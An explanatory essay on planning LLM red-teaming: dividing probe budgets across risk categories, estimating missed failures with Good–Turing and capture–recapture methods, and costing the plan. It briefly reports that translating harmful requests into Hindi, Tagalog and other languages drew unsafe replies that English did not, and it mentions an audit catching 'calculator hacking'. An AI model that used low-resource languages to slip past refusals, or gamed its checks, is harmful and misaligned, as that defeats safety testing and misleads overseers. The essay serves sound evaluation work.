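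As a demonstration, Gaikwad put 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, in six languages. The model gave no unsafe replies in English and 35 in 375 attempts across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Software translated the requests and a small model graded the replies, with no native speaker checking them. The 375 attempts are the same 75 requests translated five times, so they provide less evidence than 375 separate requests. Still, the result fits the pattern in Singapore's contests, where testing only in English would have made some failures look rarer than they were.

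Gaikwad goes too far in arguing that automation can't detect a missing category. OpenAI's automated audit found calculator hacking in replayed conversations although it wasn't on a list, but OpenAI ran that test after people knew about the behaviour. The argument is much stronger for attack generators like GPT-Red, which aren't rewarded for finding a new goal.

### Has anyone compared the rules on equal budgets?

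No published study appears to have given two of the four selection rules the same budget and compared the range of failures each found. The closest studies make narrower comparisons.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the highest bias scores found 55% of the harmed candidates, while reviewing a random 5% found 6%. However, the study counted only one kind of harm, and a score that finds more cases of a known bias may not help find other biases.

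In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), one 180-second automated search found five working attacks, all of the same type, while three 60-second searches found three attacks of two types. These counts are tiny, and the long search also used a more heavily optimised attacker, so the division of time may not have caused the difference.

Ranking AI attackers by success can also give a different order than ranking them by variety. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports tests on one deliberately vulnerable program. Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited it in 85% of its runs. GPT-4o-mini did so in only 56% but took 98 different paths in 100 runs. A tester confirming a known weakness would choose Gemini, while one looking for as many routes as possible would probably choose GPT-4o-mini.

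*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) fixes the number of queries and counts how many of six threat categories an automated attacker reaches. A researcher could use the same count to compare a vote, an expert team, a bounty and a generator, provided each got the same budget and the same people graded the results. The researcher would also need to count failures outside the six categories.

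### The chance that the next probe shows something new

Until somebody runs that comparison, a tester can at least estimate how much a given method has missed. One estimate comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked on it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It uses only the kinds of failure that appeared exactly once:

chance that the next probe shows a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / number of probes

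If 1,000 probes showed 20 kinds of failure exactly once each, the next probe has about a 2% chance of showing a new kind. This is because a probe picked at random from the 1,000 has a 20 in 1,000 chance of having shown a kind of failure that none of the other 999 did. The next probe is in almost the same position, so it should have almost the same chance. Kinds of failure that appeared more than once don't affect the estimate.

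Software testers use this estimate when they run a program on large numbers of random inputs. In an example from *STADS* (2018), a testing tool had tried 63.6 million inputs on an image-processing program after 12 hours. Exactly one input had taken each of 447 routes through the program's code, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new route was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was below one in a million. The tool had found no crashes, but the estimate still gave the tester a reason to continue after 12 hours.

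A 2% chance could come from one unseen kind of failure or from hundreds of rarer ones. A second formula used in *STADS* gives a rough minimum for the number of unseen kinds. It squares the number of kinds seen once and divides the result by double the number seen twice. If 20 kinds had appeared once and 10 had appeared twice, the minimum would be 20² / (2 × 10), or about 20 unseen kinds.

These estimates are imprecise for small tests. If the tester repeated the 1,000-probe test, 12 or 28 kinds, instead of 20, might easily appear once, giving an estimate of 1.2% or 2.8%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that holds for every distribution of failures, but with 1,000 probes it only places the estimate within 16 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing an error below one point would take about 257,000 probes. The error is usually much smaller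 than the guaranteed limit, but a difference between 2% and 3% could easily be due to chance.

The estimate also depends on how finely the tester sorts failures. A tester who counts all privacy leaks as one kind of failure will see fewer kinds that appear only once than a tester who separates leaks by cause, and will get a lower estimate from the same results.

The biggest restriction is that the next probe must come from the same selection rule as the others. *STADS* states this limit for software, where the estimate covers only inputs the particular tool can generate.

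Attack generators that learn from their results violate even this condition. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimates put the remaining risk far too low when a testing tool adapts as it runs. A tester might have to run the tool for orders of magnitude longer to actually reach the estimated risk. A similar error occurs when a generator converges on a few approaches. Suppose its last 1,000 successes all used the same seven approaches, each many times. No approach appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero, although approaches the generator abandoned in training may still work.

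A tester may also want to know about conditions that the test reached but barely explored. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing estimate to cover any condition with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. The extended estimate matches the definition of a coverage gap more closely, since three probes in a category are rarely enough to conclude anything.

### Estimating the total from two teams

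Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, works from the overlap between two searches. Suppose team A finds 40 failures, team B finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Team A found 12 of team B's 30, or 40%. If team A found the same share of all the failures, its 40 are 40% of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 58 different failures, so about 42 remain. The calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to find.

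Convergence violates both assumptions. Suppose there really are 100 failures, 40 in familiar topics and 60 in unfamiliar ones, and both teams concentrate on the familiar topics:

| | Familiar topics | Unfamiliar topics | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that exist | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Found by team A | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Found by team B | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Expected on both lists | 19.2 | 0.8 | 20 |

The teams found as many failures as before, but now they share 20. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20, or 60. The two lists contain 50 different failures, so the teams would conclude that only ten remain to be found, when 50 do. If neither team had looked at the unfamiliar topics, the estimate could not have counted the 60 failures in them.

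In medicine, the same problem arises when one doctor reports a case to two registers. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, this kind of link between sources makes the estimated total too low, and avoiding overlap makes it too high. Two red teams that agree to divide the topics between them would therefore overestimate the total. The review recommends at least three sources, because it's impossible to tell from two lists alone whether one influenced the other.

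Adding testers does help when each works separately. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several versions of capture-recapture on faults that NASA professionals found in software requirements. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. For larger groups, the paper recommends a version that allows for some faults being harder to find than others.

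Several search methods can all miss the same cases. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine tools for finding passwords and access keys that web applications expose by mistake. All nine missed 27 (14%) of the 194 known examples, which only manual analysis found. The overlap among the tools' findings could not have revealed those 27 by itself.

Two red teams should therefore treat their estimate as a likely minimum. Planting known faults is another way to check the teams. Briand and colleagues describe an early version of this for software, and the objection that planted faults tend to be easier to find than natural ones. A developer could train a test copy of a model to misbehave in a neglected category and see whether either team noticed.

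### Dividing 20,000 probes

If every selection rule misses some weaknesses, a developer has a reason to pay for more than one. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) states that the chance of a weakness surviving several rounds of testing is at most the product of its chances of surviving each one. Suppose automated tests can never find a particular weakness, while human testers have a 20% chance of finding and fixing it in each round. The weakness has a 33% chance of surviving five rounds with human testers, but it is certain to survive automated tests alone, however large their budget.

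Now suppose a developer has 20,000 probes and takes the 22 items in the EU's Code of Practice as its list of categories. Experts have marked three of them as especially severe. This is one possible division:

| Part of the budget | Probes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 300 for each of the 22 categories | 6,600 | A 95% chance of catching a 1% failure in any one category |
| 2,700 more for each of the three severe categories | 8,100 | A 95% chance of catching a 0.1% failure in any one of them |
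| A random sample of real conversations | 3,000 | A 95% chance of meeting a failure that occurs in one conversation in 1,000, listed or not |
| A reserve for unlisted risks | 2,300 | Open-ended testing, and follow-up of anything strange |

The minimum protects categories that nobody finds interesting. Prandi and colleagues used one when they drew 597 questions for experts to label, taking at least 30 from every test set. If they had sampled in proportion to size, only two or three would have come from TruthfulQA. But because their minimum applied to test sets, it didn't protect individual risks.

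Experts should set the extra shares for severe harms before testing starts, because rare failures give little early warning. A vote could help divide any remaining money among the other categories, as long as every category keeps its minimum. For failures much rarer than 0.1%, the developer may learn more from extreme-value forecasting than from a few thousand extra probes.

The reserve is for unlisted risks that the sample of past use would also miss. Part of it should go to people whose languages, jobs or circumstances differ from the developer's. They could take starting points from an outside source, such as the time-use survey in the bias study. The rest should stay unspent until testing begins, so that it can be used to follow up unexpected results.

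Compare this plan with an equal split of about 909 probes for each category:

| Failure | Chance of detection, equal split | Chance of detection, divided budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of probes in an ordinary category | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.1% of probes in an ordinary category | 60% | 26% |
| 0.1% of probes in a severe category | 60% | 95% |
| An unlisted kind, in 0.1% of real conversations | 0% | 95% |

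The divided budget is less likely to catch rare failures in the 19 ordinary categories but more likely to catch them in the severe ones, and it may also find risks outside the list. The figures assume that probes are independent and that the grader recognises every failure it sees. The second assumption is doubtful for unlisted risks, so 95% is the best case for them.

### What the plan costs

Counting probes is a poor way to divide a budget because their costs differ so much. The agent tests that Hugging Face described cost about $1.84 per run. At that price, the 17,700 probes outside the reserve would cost about $33,000. The 2,300 reserve probes would cost $69,000 if people wrote and judged them at an assumed $30 each. The reserve would then take 11.5% of the probes but about two-thirds of the money, which makes it an obvious target for cuts.

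The developer can use the Good–Turing estimate to check whether the expensive probes are worth buying. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes a method that estimates, at each step, how likely each of several sources is to supply something new. Suppose 200 probes by outside testers have shown eight kinds of failure exactly once each, and 1,000 automated probes have shown two. The estimated chance of finding a new kind is then 4% per human probe and 0.2% per automated probe. Another $1,000 buys 33 human probes, which should show about 1.3 new kinds, or 543 automated ones, which should show about 1.1. The human probes are therefore slightly better value, even though each costs 16 times as much.

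That small difference could be chance, because so few failures were seen exactly once. The estimate also gives every new kind of failure equal weight, so the developer should still consider severity.

### The objection to spreading probes thinly

A developer might object, with some reason, that a budget spread over 22 categories supports no firm conclusion about any of them. After 300 probes with no failures, an ordinary category could still have a failure rate of 1%. With 909 clean probes, the number each category would get under an equal split, that limit would fall to 0.33%. If all 19 ordinary categories had a 1% failure rate, the divided budget would have only about a 38% chance of finding a failure in all of them.

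Gaikwad's experiment shows how weak the conclusions become with smaller samples. One group of 25 English requests produced no unsafe replies, but the 95% interval still allowed an unsafe rate of up to 13.3%. In Hindi, five of the 25 replies were unsafe, with an interval of 8.9% to 39.1%. In Tagalog, three were unsafe, with an interval of 4.2% to 30%. These results are too imprecise to show whether Hindi or Tagalog was safer.

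But the 25 Hindi requests did reveal a problem that the English ones had missed, and finding it took far less evidence than measuring it would. The minimum in each category is likewise a first search for common failures. If the search finds one, the developer can use probes from the reserve to estimate how often it occurs. If it finds none, the developer should report the number of probes and the highest failure rate consistent with that result. In their 2024 review of red teaming, Feffer and colleagues also ask organisers to record why they prioritised one vulnerability over others.

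The objection holds below a certain budget. With 2,000 probes, each of the 22 categories would get about 91, which gives only a 60% chance of catching a failure that occurs 1% of the time. The developer would do better to give six categories 300 probes each, spend the remaining 200 on real conversations and state publicly that the other 16 categories went untested. Testing a different six each time would cover the list in four releases. The three severe categories should be in every round, though, even if that slows the rotation.
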